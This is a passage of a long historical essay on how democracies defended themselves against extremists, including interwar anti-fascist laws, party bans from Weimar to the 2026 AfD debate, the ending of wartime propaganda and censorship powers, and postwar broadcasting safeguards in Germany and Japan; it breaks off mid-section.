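| Target of the law | Example |
|---|---|
| Rebellion and treason | Belgium strengthened its criminal law in 1934 |
| Subversive parties | Czechoslovakia's government gained the power in 1933 to dissolve any party it considered a danger to the state |
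| Party uniforms and symbols | Sweden, 1933 |
| Private armies | France, 1936 |
| Weapons | Britain, 1937 |
| Abuse of parliament | Belgium stopped members of parliament from resigning just to force a by-election, 1937 |
| Incitement against a section of the population | The Netherlands, 1934 |
| Disrupted meetings and provocative marches | Britain, 1936 |
| Attacks on democratic institutions in speech or print | Finland banned the spreading of false rumours, 1934 |
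| Praise for political criminals | Finland, 1934 |
| Propaganda among soldiers | Britain, 1934 |
| Extremists in public service | Czechoslovakia's law of 1933 covered teachers and even judges |
| Undercover subversion | Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries set up special political police |
| Foreign propaganda and agents | Switzerland barred foreign officials from exercising authority on its soil in 1935, after Gestapo agents kidnapped a journalist |

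Loewenstein mentions radio only under the last type, where he thought democracies could apparently do nothing about foreign transmitters. He listed no law against extremists on domestic radio, presumably because governments already had other ways to keep them off the air.

Loewenstein claimed that fascism had not got out of control in any democratic country that had passed laws against anti-democratic movements. This is weak evidence that the laws worked, because by his own account Nazis had won no seats in the national parliaments of Sweden, Norway and Denmark, so there was little to control there. Germany had passed such laws too, and he explained its collapse by calling them half-hearted and late. If only effective laws count, his claim cannot be disproved. He did add that the best statutes were worthless without an "indomitable will to survive".

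### What Weimar tried

Germany passed a Law for the Protection of the Republic in July 1922, a month after right-wing assassins killed the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau. The law let the authorities ban hostile organisations and meetings. Loewenstein wrote that Bavaria openly defied it, that judges weakened it, and that parliament renewed it in 1930 in a feeble form.

The authorities also banned Hitler's party after his failed putsch of November 1923, but he refounded it in February 1925. Bavaria then barred him from speaking in public until March 1927, and Prussia did so until September 1928. The Nazis won only 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, but this is weak evidence that the speaking bans worked, because Bavaria had lifted its ban more than a year earlier and the economy was doing fairly well. Selb and Munzert found that Hitler's speeches usually moved the vote by less than a percentage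 point, which also suggests that the bans lost him few votes.

The most serious measure was an emergency decree, signed by Hindenburg in April 1932, that dissolved the SA, the Nazis' uniformed private army of several hundred thousand members. Interior ministers of the larger states had pressed for it. Within weeks General Kurt von Schleicher, who wanted the Nazis' cooperation, was working to bring down the ministers responsible. Papen became chancellor in early June and lifted the ban in mid-June in return for Hitler's temporary tolerance of his government. The election campaign that followed was exceptionally violent. In July, Papen used street fighting in Altona that left 18 people dead as his pretext for removing Prussia's government, one of the most willing to enforce the law against the Nazis.

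The German state had the legal power to dissolve the SA and used it, but the ban lasted about two months because the president and his advisers came to prefer a deal with Hitler.

### Britain's Public Order Act

Britain acted later and against a much weaker movement. Parliament passed the Public Order Act in December 1936, two months after anti-fascists blocked a march by Oswald Mosley's British Union of Fascists through the East End of London. The act banned political uniforms and private armies, let the police reroute marches, and let the authorities ban them for up to three months, but it did not ban any party. Loewenstein thought it had come "very belatedly".

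The act took away some of the movement's spectacle, but the movement had already passed its peak. Historians estimate that its membership fell from about 50,000 in 1934 to about 5,000 in 1935, after violence at one of Mosley's rallies and the loss of the *Daily Mail*'s support. Membership then partly recovered and seems to have kept growing slowly after the act. In March 1937 Mosley's candidates won 23% of the vote in one East London district, though no seats. In 1940 the government used wartime powers to shut the movement down and imprisoned Mosley without trial.

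Police also used the act after the movement it targeted was gone, charging thousands of pickets under its ban on threatening or insulting behaviour during the miners' strike of 1984–85.

### Laws or coalitions

Capoccia's comparison offers a better test, because all five of his countries faced a serious challenge. The table sets their laws beside the conduct of moderate parties and heads of state, which he thinks mattered more:

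| Country | Special laws | Moderate parties closest to the extremists | Head of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (survived) | Extensive | Most turned away from the Lapua Movement after 1931 | Used emergency powers against its revolt |
| Czechoslovakia (survived until Munich) | The most extensive | Right-wing Agrarians sought a deal with German nationalists but lost the argument | Helped to hold the coalition together |
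| Belgium (survived) | Fewer | Catholic leaders resisted an alliance with the Rexists | Pressed three parties into a joint government |
| Italy (fell) | No party ban | Many Liberals and conservatives allied with the Fascists | Refused to sign a decree of martial law in 1922 |
| Germany (fell) | The 1922 law, and emergency decrees in 1931–32 | The German National People's Party allied with the Nazis | Appointed Hitler |

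Belgium's democracy survived with fewer special laws, and Germany's fell even though it had some, so strong special laws were neither necessary nor sufficient. They may still have helped, since the coalitions that held together were the ones that passed and used them.

Czechoslovakia's government banned the main German nationalist parties in October 1933, and most of their members moved to a new party under Konrad Henlein. According to Capoccia, ministers argued throughout 1934 about banning Henlein's party too. Agrarian politicians hoped to bring it into a right-wing coalition. President Tomáš Masaryk let it stand in the 1935 election, partly to avoid splitting the government and partly because he expected parliament to moderate it. The party won about two-thirds of the German vote.

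Loewenstein still considered the Czechoslovak laws a success, because the threat of dissolution made Henlein's party follow the rules and kept it from building an army. That was an achievement, but it did not win back the party's voters. Edvard Beneš, who succeeded Masaryk, toured the German districts promising equal treatment, and in February 1937 the government agreed to give Germans more civil service jobs and public contracts. Henlein's party nevertheless went on to help Hitler break up the country.

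Belgium's government also combined pressure with persuasion. It banned a Rexist mass rally, refused the Rexist leader Léon Degrelle airtime on state radio and sped up trials of his followers. Meanwhile, the prime minister and other democratic leaders toured the country to warn voters about him. Capoccia finds it hard to imagine persuasion working in these countries without the deterrent effect of repression.

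His explanation is nearly circular, because saying that democracy survived where moderate parties refused to ally with its enemies is almost the same as saying that it survived where politicians defended it. It avoids circularity by showing how close the decisions were. Factions inside the Belgian Catholic party and the Czechoslovak Agrarians wanted the alliance that their German and Italian counterparts made, but they lost.

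### Leaders who suspended democracy themselves

The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who had helped write Austria's constitution, rejected the whole approach. In his essay *Verteidigung der Demokratie* ("Defence of Democracy", 1932), he argued that a democracy which holds on to power against the will of the majority, even by force, is no longer a democracy, and that government by the people cannot survive against the people. If a majority turned against democracy, he wrote, democrats should stay loyal to their principles as a sailor stays with a sinking ship, in the hope that the ideal of freedom would revive later.

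Kelsen's case is strongest where most voters really do want to end democracy. That hardly describes Germany, where the Nazis never won a majority in a free election and were still a minority when Hitler took office. Dissolving the SA in 1932 did not override a majority, and a private army that beats up opponents makes elections less free. But his argument also warns against leaders who claim to be saving democracy while they make themselves impossible to remove. Three of them did this within 15 months:

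- **Austria:** Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss used a procedural crisis to shut down parliament in March 1933 and ruled by decree. He banned the Communists and the Nazis, then crushed the Social Democrats in February 1934. They had won more votes than any other party at the last election and supported the constitution.
- **Estonia:** Konstantin Päts, the acting head of state, declared a state of emergency in March 1934, weeks before an election that the far-right Vaps Movement had a good chance of winning. He arrested its leaders and said they were planning a coup, for which historians have found little evidence. By 1935 he had suspended the other parties too.
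- **Latvia:** Prime Minister Kārlis Ulmanis seized power in May 1934, citing threats from extremists, and banned every party, including his own.

Loewenstein judged Dollfuss, Päts and Ulmanis inconsistently. He condemned Dollfuss only from February 1934, although Dollfuss had closed parliament 11 months earlier. During those months, he wrote, Austria had seemed to be on a similar course to Finland and Estonia. He praised Estonia as a "striking illustration of militant democracy", accepted the story of a fascist plot there and believed the suspension of constitutional government was temporary. Päts stayed in power until the Soviet Union occupied Estonia in 1940. Loewenstein listed Latvia among the authoritarian states without discussing Ulmanis's reasons.

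Estonia is the most damaging case for Karl Loewenstein's theory of militant democracy, because his test could not distinguish a defender of democracy from a man ending it. A better test is whether the leader can still lose office. In Finland, Svinhufvud faced an actual revolt, but elections still went ahead afterwards with the opposition taking part. He lost the presidency to Kyösti Kallio in 1937. In Estonia, Päts cancelled an election in which he was a candidate.

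Loewenstein was not much troubled by this, because he had lost faith in ordinary democracy. He ended by recommending a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy in which liberal-minded men would govern but remain answerable to the people. Croce, in *Democracy*, calls his outlook a form of conservatism that could itself harm democracy. Support for party bans is also weak evidence of someone's loyalties. The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in 1932 that the Weimar Republic should ban both the Nazis and the Communists to survive, and he joined the Nazi Party the next year.

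### Party bans in West Germany

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, adopted militant democracy but took the decision to ban parties away from ministers. Article 21 declares parties unconstitutional if they seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban them, at the request of the government or either house of parliament, and at least six of its eight judges must agree. Another article protects human dignity and the basic principles of democracy from constitutional amendment. Päts could not have banned his rivals by decree under these rules, although a court offers less protection against a government that already controls it.

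Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has banned two parties. In 1952 it banned the Socialist Reich Party, a Nazi successor party that had won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony the year before. In 1956 it banned the Communist Party, which had won 2.2% nationally in 1953. By common estimates, prosecutors had investigated more than 100,000 suspected Communists by the late 1960s, and courts convicted several thousand. West German democracy lasted, but nobody can say how much the bans contributed, because the country also had rapid economic growth, Allied troops and a large conservative party that absorbed much of the right.

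An attempt to ban Germany's far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) collapsed in 2003 because the intelligence services had informants in its leadership. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the party's aims were unconstitutional but refused to ban it, because it found no evidence that the party could achieve them. The court had not required any prospect of success when it banned the Communist Party in 1956. Parliament then amended the Basic Law to let the court cut off such parties' public funding, and in 2024 the court cut off funding for the NPD's renamed successor.

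The 2017 standard protects small parties from unnecessary bans, but it makes a ban legally possible only when it is politically difficult. Germany has faced that problem with the Alternative for Germany (AfD), which came second in the 2025 federal election with 20.8% of the vote. None of the parties banned in Finland, Czechoslovakia or West Germany was that large. Austria's Social Democrats were larger, but Dollfuss needed artillery to suppress them.

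Pressure for a case to ban the AfD grew during 2026. In June the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, concluded in an opinion of about 1,500 pages that the party was unconstitutional, according to *Bundestagsabgeordnete drängen nach Gutachten auf AfD-Verbotsprüfung* (2026). In August, ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported that at least 1,051 lawyers had called for immediate proceedings. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and Cem Özdemir, premier of Baden-Württemberg, proposed a case focused on four eastern state branches. They did not expect the court to ban the whole party, according to ntv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026).

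Opponents of a ban on the AfD have practical objections as well as principled ones. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz thinks the legal hurdles are very high, and that the Bavarian premier, Markus Söder, fears making the party a martyr. Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, warns that a case could take years and still fail. The law professor Frauke Rostalski argues that excluding the party would damage trust in the state and leave its voters' concerns about migration and the economy unaddressed. In a poll in May, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one. Stefan Möller (2026) replied for the AfD that its successes had frayed its opponents' nerves.

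After the AfD did very well in Saxony-Anhalt's state election in September, some conservatives became more open to a ban. Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked for a federal and state working group to examine the party. *Sieben Länderchefs wollen Bund-Länder-AG für AfD-Verbotsprüfung* (2026) reports that by the middle of the month, seven Christian Democratic and Social Democratic premiers were willing in principle to set one up. *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026) reports that politicians were still arguing about the group in early December, ahead of a meeting of state premiers on 10 December. Applying to the court for a ban would be a further step.

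Delaying a ban gives a party time to gain control of the authorities that would act against it, a risk Weimar also faced. An AfD interior minister from Saxony-Anhalt could attend the conference of Germany's interior ministers by the spring, according to *Bei der IMK steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (Clasmann, 2026). The state's interior ministry runs its domestic intelligence service, which has classed the AfD's state branch as extremist since 2023, so the minister would oversee the officials who collect evidence for a ban. Wilhelm Frick held the same kind of post in Thuringia in 1930, three years before he took over Germany's interior ministry, and used it to put Nazis into the police.

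In Capoccia's terms, the Christian Democrats are now the moderate party closest to the challenger. His cases suggest that it matters more whether they keep refusing to govern with the AfD than whether the court bans it. Votes from other parties have already helped elect an AfD politician speaker of Saxony-Anhalt's parliament, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *SPD-Forderung an Innenministerkonferenz* (2026).

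## Whether democracies gave up their wartime propaganda powers

Propaganda and censorship, like laws against extremists, are easier to defend if they lapse when the danger passes. In both world wars the United States and Britain gave officials wide powers over news, film and radio. Afterwards they quickly gave up most of the powers they had used on their own citizens. But both kept aiming propaganda at foreigners, Britain secretly went on feeding material to its own press, and France kept a state radio monopoly for nearly four decades.

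### What the wartime agencies could do

President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information in April 1917, a week after the United States entered the First World War, and put the journalist George Creel in charge. Its staff produced films, posters, pamphlets and a daily bulletin. Radio had no mass audience yet, so Creel relied on 75,000 volunteers, the Four Minute Men, who gave short patriotic speeches in cinemas while projectionists changed reels. The committee also wrote the nominally voluntary rules by which newspapers censored war news. Creel insisted that he never sought power to punish speech, but he had little need of it, because the Post Office could refuse to carry a publication and federal prosecutors charged about 2,000 people under the Espionage and Sedition Acts.

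Reporters caught the committee in several falsehoods. In early 1918 it announced that American-built battle planes were on their way to France, when there was only one, which engineers were still testing. The committee's reputation influenced how the government handled publicity and censorship in the next war. ibiblio's *Informing the Public*, a history of the wartime administration, describes how Franklin Roosevelt chose in December 1941 to separate publicity from press censorship rather than copy Wilson, who had let Creel run both.

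Byron Price, an Associated Press executive, ran the new Office of Censorship. He could stop any letter, cable or radio message crossing the border, but he could not compel American newspapers or stations to do anything. They followed a short voluntary code against reporting subjects such as troop movements, factory output and the weather. The rules for Price's press staff barred them from interfering with editorial opinion and required them to make every request public. In early 1942 the attorney general advised Price that he had almost unlimited authority over broadcasting. Price chose not to use it because he feared that a wartime takeover of radio would become a permanent government monopoly.

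Even this restrained system helped the sitting president. The code covered the president's movements, and Price reported only to him, so Roosevelt in effect censored news about himself. He used the code to hide private weekend trips and possibly his failing health during the 1944 election. Price wrote privately that Roosevelt had "greatly abused" the press's cooperation.

The Office of War Information was created in June 1942, under the radio commentator Elmer Davis, to explain the war at home and abroad. *A Guide to the Microfilm Edition of Information Control and Propaganda* (Culbert and Mitchell, 1986) reports that Roosevelt did not want a central office that critics could compare to Goebbels's ministry. Davis therefore could not censor news or make other departments follow his directives. His staff read 1,652 film scripts, but the studios could ignore their advice.

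Britain's Ministry of Information combined more of these jobs. It opened the day after Britain declared war in September 1939, issued official news, ran publicity campaigns and monitored morale. The Past's *Information at War* reports that it also censored newspapers and the BBC, and had more than 7,000 staff by 1944. The Home Secretary, however, held the power to close a newspaper.

### Regulation 2D and the *Daily Worker*

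The British government's first wartime rules made it an offence to try to influence public opinion in ways that might harm the war effort. World Socialist Movement's *The New Defence Regulations* reprints a Home Secretary's statement that ministers cut these rules back sharply after MPs objected in October 1939. The government strengthened them again in 1940, when a German invasion looked possible, and by that summer it had two ways to act against a newspaper. Under Regulation 2C, the Home Secretary had to warn the paper and watch it for some weeks before prosecuting. Under Regulation 2D, he could ban it without a court's agreement if he was satisfied that it systematically published matter "calculated to foment opposition" to the war.

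On 21 January 1941 Herbert Morrison, the Labour Home Secretary in Churchill's coalition, used Defence Regulation 2D to ban the Communist *Daily Worker* and a newsletter, *The Week*. Since late 1939 the *Daily Worker* had told its readers that the war served only a privileged class. Hansard's *Daily Worker and The Week Suppression* records Morrison admitting that he based the ban on the paper's settled policy and that no recent article had prompted it.

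A week later Morrison defended this choice in the Commons. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1941) records him telling MPs that a prosecution under 2C might take up to four months, and that the owners could then start again on another press the next day. He also said that the Weimar Republic's weak government had let revolutionary parties grow. Only six MPs voted with his chief critic, Aneurin Bevan, and the other teller on Bevan's side. Morrison promised, on the prime minister's authority, that the emergency powers would "vanish with the advent of victory and peace".

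In February 1941 the British government refused to let banned newspapers appeal to the courts. A junior minister argued that the Commons should judge a ban early and could not do so while judges were considering it (Hansard, 1941). The Commons was a weak check because, as Bevan had already pointed out, every party in the House was involved in the government.

The ban also continued after its stated reason had gone. British Communists began to support the war as soon as Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, but Morrison did not lift the ban until 26 August 1942. Papers Past's *Communist Papers* reports that he attached a warning. In January 1941 he had told MPs that the government would never dream of using its powers to stop criticism. Fourteen months later he threatened to use 2D against the *Daily Mirror*, a mass-circulation paper that supported the war, over a cartoon of a shipwrecked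 sailor that ministers read as an attack on profiteers. MPs and other newspapers protested, and the *Mirror* kept publishing.

### How the powers ended

| Power | Began | Size | Ended | Time after victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee on Public Information | April 1917 | 75,000 volunteer speakers; net cost of about $4.9 million | August 1919 | Nine months, though work at home stopped at the armistice |
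| Office of War Information | June 1942 | Budget of $58 million before the cuts of 1945 | September 1945 | One month |
| Office of Censorship | December 1941 | About 14,000 staff at its peak | November 1945 | Three months |
| Ministry of Information | September 1939 | More than 7,000 staff in 1944 | March 1946 | Seven months |
| Regulation 2D | 1940 | No staff of its own | May 1945 | One day after victory in Europe |

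Congress restrained the Office of War Information while the war was still going on. In spring 1943 the office distributed 2.5 million copies of a pamphlet called *Negroes and the War*. Black readers considered it racist, and white southerners saw it as an attack on segregation. In June, southern congressmen joined northern opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal in cutting the domestic branch's money so far that it nearly closed. The branch's remaining budget is usually given as $2.75 million. Culbert and Mitchell put it at $50,000 a year, but that is hard to reconcile with their own statement that 92% of the office's money then went overseas, because the other 8% of a budget in the tens of millions would be a few million dollars.

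Cold War Radio Museum's *How Congress Exposed, Defunded and Stopped Domestic U.S. Government Propaganda in 1943* attributes the cuts to a better motive, bipartisan concern about partisan and sometimes deceptive taxpayer-funded pro-Soviet material. Members probably had both motives. Congress stopped most domestic government propaganda in the middle of a war, but some members acted to protect segregation.

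By May 1945 President Harry Truman had proposed cutting the Office of War Information's total budget from $58 million to $42 million. The House voted for $18 million, urged on, according to Time, by the Scripps-Howard newspapers. Generals George Marshall and Dwight Eisenhower objected that the army still needed the office's help. Japan's surrender removed that argument, and on 31 August Truman abolished the office, saying its domestic work was "no longer as necessary as it was" (Truman Library, 1945). Byron Price, who ran the Office of Censorship, had acted sooner, hanging a sign reading "out of business" outside his office the day after Japan surrendered.

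In Britain, Morrison kept his promise about 2D. On 9 May 1945 the government revoked 84 general defence regulations entirely and 25 in part, according to Press' *British Defence Regulations* (1945). These included both newspaper regulations and the one used to imprison Mosley. Officials had made this easier by sorting the regulations in advance into stages for revocation, as History Commons' *Summary of Proposals for Revocation or Retention of Defence Regulations* shows.

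Economic controls lasted much longer. The main emergency Act lapsed in February 1946, but another law kept some of its powers in force, and Hansard (1950) lists defence regulations that ministers wanted to continue in October 1950. Shortages continued after the war, so ministers still had a use for those controls.

The Ministry of Information took longer to close than its American counterparts because ministers disagreed about what should replace it. The historian Henry Irving writes that its best-regarded minister, Brendan Bracken, wanted to close it as soon as the war ended, while others wanted to keep its work within government. In December 1945 the new prime minister, Clement Attlee, told MPs that the ministry would close but that information services had an "important and permanent part" in modern government (Hansard, 1945). He also promised not to alter the BBC's independence.

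### What governments kept

The Central Office of Information, which Attlee's government set up to replace the wartime Ministry of Information, opened in April 1946. It made films, posters and leaflets for departments that asked for them, but could not start campaigns of its own. It closed in the winter of 2011–12.

In January 1948, less than two years after closing the ministry, Attlee's government set up the Information Research Department in the Foreign Office without telling Parliament. The department wrote anti-communist briefings and passed them to journalists, trade unionists and politicians in Britain as well as abroad, concealing where they came from. Much of its money came from secret funds. Attlee had told MPs in 1945 to put questions about information policy to the ministers concerned, but MPs did not know the department existed, so they could not ask about it. The Foreign Secretary,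 David Owen, closed it in 1977, and newspapers revealed its existence the next year.

The US government's foreign radio service, Voice of America, moved to the State Department in 1945. Truman promised then not to try to outdo other countries' information programmes, but the Cold War soon changed that. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 gave foreign broadcasting a permanent legal basis. It also began to limit domestic use. Congress meant the programmes for foreigners, and Americans could at most examine the material on request. Congress tightened these limits in 1972, and in 1985 it banned using the programmes' funding to influence American opinion. A law that took effect in 2013 lets the broadcasters give their programmes to Americans who ask for them, but it kept the 1985 ban.

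These limits applied only to the foreign information agencies, not to the CIA, which secretly funded Radio Free Europe until 1971. From 1950, a campaign called the Crusade for Freedom asked Americans to donate to the station as though it were private. Americans therefore received government-backed propaganda about a station that broadcast to foreigners.

The Communications Act of 1934, which governs American broadcasting, also kept its emergency clause, section 606. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, the president may close radio stations or put them under government control. No president has used the clause to take over the domestic networks. But the president decides whether there is an emergency, and lawyers disagree about whether the clause could apply to the internet.

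France kept the most direct power, a state monopoly on radio. The provisional government created it in March 1945 by cancelling the licences of private stations, which had operated alongside state ones before the war. Alain Peyrefitte, who became information minister in 1962, recalled his predecessor showing him a row of buttons on the desk for summoning the heads of broadcasting and telling him to call them each day to settle the evening news. A later government abolished the ministry in 1969, but private radio became legal only in 1981–82, after the Socialists came to power.

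### Which conditions made dismantling likely

Four conditions seem to have helped. The table compares them across the cases, and some entries are matters of judgement.

| Power | Clear end to the emergency | Temporary staff | Legislature openly controlled the money | Hostile press | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee on Public Information | Yes | Yes | Partly; Wilson had an emergency fund | Increasingly | Closed |
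| Office of War Information at home | Not in 1943 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Lost most of its money in 1943 |
| Office of Censorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Closed |
| Ministry of Information | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, early in the war | Closed, with a smaller successor |
| Regulation 2D | Yes | No staff | No budget | Divided | Revoked |
| Information Research Department | No | No | No | Mostly unaware of it | Lasted 29 years |
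| Voice of America | No | No | Yes | Mostly indifferent | Still exists, after deep cuts in 2025 |
| Section 606 | No | No staff | No budget | Mostly indifferent | Still law |
| French radio monopoly | Not tied to the war | No | Yes, but the government usually had a majority | Mixed | Lasted about 37 years |

A clear end to the emergency seems to have mattered most in whether democracies gave up these powers. Regulation 2D had no budget to cut or staff waiting to go home, but it ended because ministers had named the event that would end it. A hostile press mattered less. Newspapers liked Price, who the American Civil Liberties Union said had "censored the press and made them like it", and he closed his office without pressure from them.

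The case of the Office of War Information shows that legislators can act against a propaganda agency before an emergency ends if they control its money and distrust it. They also have to know that the agency exists. The Information Research Department escaped all four conditions because legislators did not know about it.

The effect of temporary staff is the hardest to assess, because nearly every agency that had them also had a clear end date. But they plausibly made wartime powers easier to give up, since Price and Davis were journalists with careers to return to, and most wartime officials had no interest in making censorship permanent. An agency that used obedient AI for the same work would employ far fewer people with a reason to leave.

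All nine cases also come from countries on the winning side of the war, and the powers that ended first were ones governments no longer needed, so giving them up was a modest test of restraint. The United States and Britain also rebuilt in the Second World War much of what they had dismantled after the First. British Online Archives' *A Guide to British Government Information and Propaganda, 1939-2009* describes an earlier Ministry of Information, set up in 1918 under the newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook.

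Democracies have done worse at giving up powers taken in emergencies without a clear end. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies' effects and made new ones lapse after a year unless the president renewed them. Renewal became routine, and in 2025 presidents were still renewing the emergency declared after the attacks of September 2001. A government that took emergency powers over AI because a rival country was ahead would probably face the same problem, since nobody could say when the competition was over.

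Northern Ireland is the closest test for broadcasting. In October 1988 the British Home Secretary, Douglas Hurd, barred the BBC and commercial stations from airing the voices of people speaking for Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), and for several other organisations. Broadcasters hired actors to read the words instead. The government lifted the ban in September 1994, about two weeks after the IRA declared a ceasefire, which gave ministers a clear occasion to act in a conflict that had shown no sign of ending. But Hurd had restricted the BBC without a new law, using an old power that ministers still held to forbid it to broadcast particular material, and the BBC's current agreement with the government contains a similar clause.

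France, by contrast, kept some of its emergency powers after the terrorist attacks of November 2015. Parliament extended the state of emergency six times, and the government let it expire in November 2017. By then a new law had made versions of several of those powers permanent, including restrictions on where suspects could live and travel.

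## Rebuilding German and Japanese broadcasting against capture

When Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945, the Allied armies took over their transmitters. The occupiers censored the stations and used them to govern, but expected to hand them to German and Japanese politicians within a few years. Hitler's ministers had inherited a radio system controlled by one ministry, and the Allies wanted to leave behind a system that was harder to take over. West Germany and Japan have stayed democratic, so there are about 75 years of evidence on how their safeguards worked.

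### The West German design

The British began with one station for their whole zone, Nordwestdeutscher Rundfunk (NWDR) in Hamburg. In October 1946 they put it under Hugh Carleton Greene, who had run the BBC's German Service during the war. His main task, according to bpb's *NWDR Chronik*, was to prepare the station for handover to the Germans. On 1 January 1948 a British ordinance made it Germany's first public broadcaster, a separate legal entity that no minister controlled.

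Greene put several steps between politicians and programmes. The heads of the zone's four state governments sat on a main committee with people from churches, universities, trade unions and the press. The committee elected an administrative council, which appointed the director-general and supervised the finances. The director-general was responsible for what went on the air. This spread power more widely than the BBC's system did, because ministers chose the BBC's governors.

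Political parties gained influence over the station almost at once. The administrative council's first chairman, Adolf Grimme, was a Social Democrat and a serving minister in Lower Saxony. He became director-general before the end of 1948. Greene later recalled saying at his farewell gathering that he had tried to keep the station free of party influence, and that Hamburg's mayor replied that he would not succeed.

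The Americans wanted separate stations for separate states. Tröger (2013) contrasts their decentralised system, still typical of Germany, with the single British corporation, which the northern states split in 1955. American officials made each state parliament in their zone pass its own broadcasting law, and they rejected drafts that gave state governments too much control. According to *Comparative Media Regulation in the United States and Europe* (2020), the Allies imposed regional broadcasting to stop any one political actor from monopolising the media. To capture West German radio, a party would have had to win in several state capitals, under different laws.

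According to Leibniz-HBI's *75 years of public service broadcasting in Germany*, Hans Bredow, who had overseen Weimar's radio, explained to Germans in December 1947 why they should organise broadcasting federally. Listeners still paid a licence fee, which now funded the stations without passing through the federal budget.

The Soviet zone also had regional stations at first, but they gave no protection against capture because the Communists controlled appointments in every region. In 1952 East Germany abolished its states, ended their stations' separate programmes and put all radio under a committee that answered to the government. The ruling party directed what editors covered until 1989.

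### How the German design held up

Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, disliked the regional stations' coverage and wanted a national television channel that the federal government could influence. In 1960 he set up a federally owned company to run one. Hamburg, Hesse and other states with Social Democratic governments sued. The Federal Constitutional Court barred the company from going on the air while it considered the case, and ruled against Adenauer on 28 February 1961.

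The court gave two main reasons. First, the constitution let the federal government run the technical side of transmission, but left the organisation of broadcasting and its programmes to the states. Second, neither the state nor any one group could control broadcasting. The court reasoned that the law had to guarantee a range of voices inside each broadcaster, because frequencies were scarce and television was expensive, so few people could start a rival station. Adenauer told parliament that his cabinet thought the judgment was wrong, but he obeyed it. The states then founded a second national channel, ZDF, under a treaty among themselves.

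State politicians were harder to keep out than the chancellor. In 2009 conservatives on ZDF's administrative council, led by Roland Koch, the Christian Democratic premier of Hesse, refused to renew the contract of the broadcaster's editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, although the director-general wanted to keep him. Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg challenged the ZDF treaty in the Constitutional Court. In March 2014, four years after Brender had left, the court found that politicians and others close to the state held about 44% of the seats on ZDF's 77-member television council, and a similar share of the administrative council. It capped their share at one third and ruled that governments must not have a decisive say over which members the social groups send. One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought the court should have gone further. The television council now has 60 members, 20 of them from the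 state side.

The cap also cannot stop a bishop's or a trade union's delegate from voting with a party. According to the same 2020 chapter, the media scholars Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini have argued that group delegates often share the leanings of the politicians beside them, so a board may consist mainly of like-minded partisans. On ZDF's council, members have long met in two informal caucuses, one close to the Christian Democrats and one to the Social Democrats. This is a defect, but it differs from capture because two rival parties bargaining over jobs can block each other, and neither can turn the station into its own mouthpiece.

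The court has also protected the broadcasters' funding. In 1994 it ruled that states must not use the licence fee to steer programmes. An expert commission calculates what the broadcasters need, and the states may depart from its figure only for narrow reasons. Every state parliament has to approve any change to the fee. In December 2020 Saxony-Anhalt blocked an increase of 86 cents a month that the other 15 states had accepted, because its Christian Democrats were ready to vote against it alongside the AfD. In 2021 the court put the increase into force itself. The states did not adopt the next recommended increase, due in January 2025, and ARD, the association of regional broadcasters, went back to the court together with ZDF.

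The states have since agreed on reforms, and a treaty in force since December 2025 makes the broadcasters cut specialist television channels and radio programmes. These treaties are also a weak point, because a single state can give notice to leave them. AfD politicians in Saxony-Anhalt have promised to do that if they govern. The court's past rulings would still oblige the state to provide independent public broadcasting, but a hostile government would write the first version of the replacement, and judging by the Brender case, a remedy could take five years.

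### Japan's short-lived commission

The occupation of Japan set a poor example of free radio. Oomori (2021), in *Defeat and Radio*, describes broadcasting in those years as "American radio". Allied headquarters used it to promote democracy but kept atomic bomb damage and crimes by American soldiers out of the news. Luther and Boyd (1997), in *American occupation control over broadcasting in Japan, 1945-1952*, likewise found that American controls on Japanese broadcasters were often strict.

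Three laws of 2 May 1950 set Japan's permanent broadcasting rules. The *Broadcast Law* (1950) rebuilt NHK, the wartime state broadcaster, as a public corporation and allowed private stations. A second law covered licences and frequencies. The third, the *Radio Regulatory Commission Establishment Law* (1950), moved licensing power from a ministry to a commission modelled on the American regulator.

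The prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, had not wanted an independent commission. His government had proposed one chaired by a cabinet minister, with decisions that the cabinet could overturn. He gave way after General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the occupation, wrote to him in December 1949. The occupation ended on 28 April 1952, and at the end of July Yoshida's government abolished the commission and transferred its powers to the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. On its last day the commission issued Japan's first television licence, to a private company, Nippon Television.

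Japan's commission lasted 26 months because its only strong supporter was a foreign general. Germany's regional stations had the support of state governments, which would lose power if Bonn gained it. Nobody in Japanese politics had a similar reason to fight for the commission. In 2009 the newly elected Democratic Party of Japan planned to create a new one. In *The DPJ's "Japanese FCC"*, Johnson (2009), a former member of the American commission, praised the party for giving up power "as a matter of principle". The party lost office in 2012 without creating the commission, and a ministry still issues the licences.

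NHK kept the protections of the Broadcast Law, which are weaker than Germany's. Households pay NHK a fee directly, but parliament must approve its budget every year. The prime minister appoints its governors with parliament's consent, and they choose its president. The Liberal Democratic Party has governed for almost all of the period since 1955, so one party has usually controlled both the appointments and the budget vote.

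The disputes since then mostly concern pressure, which is hard to prove:

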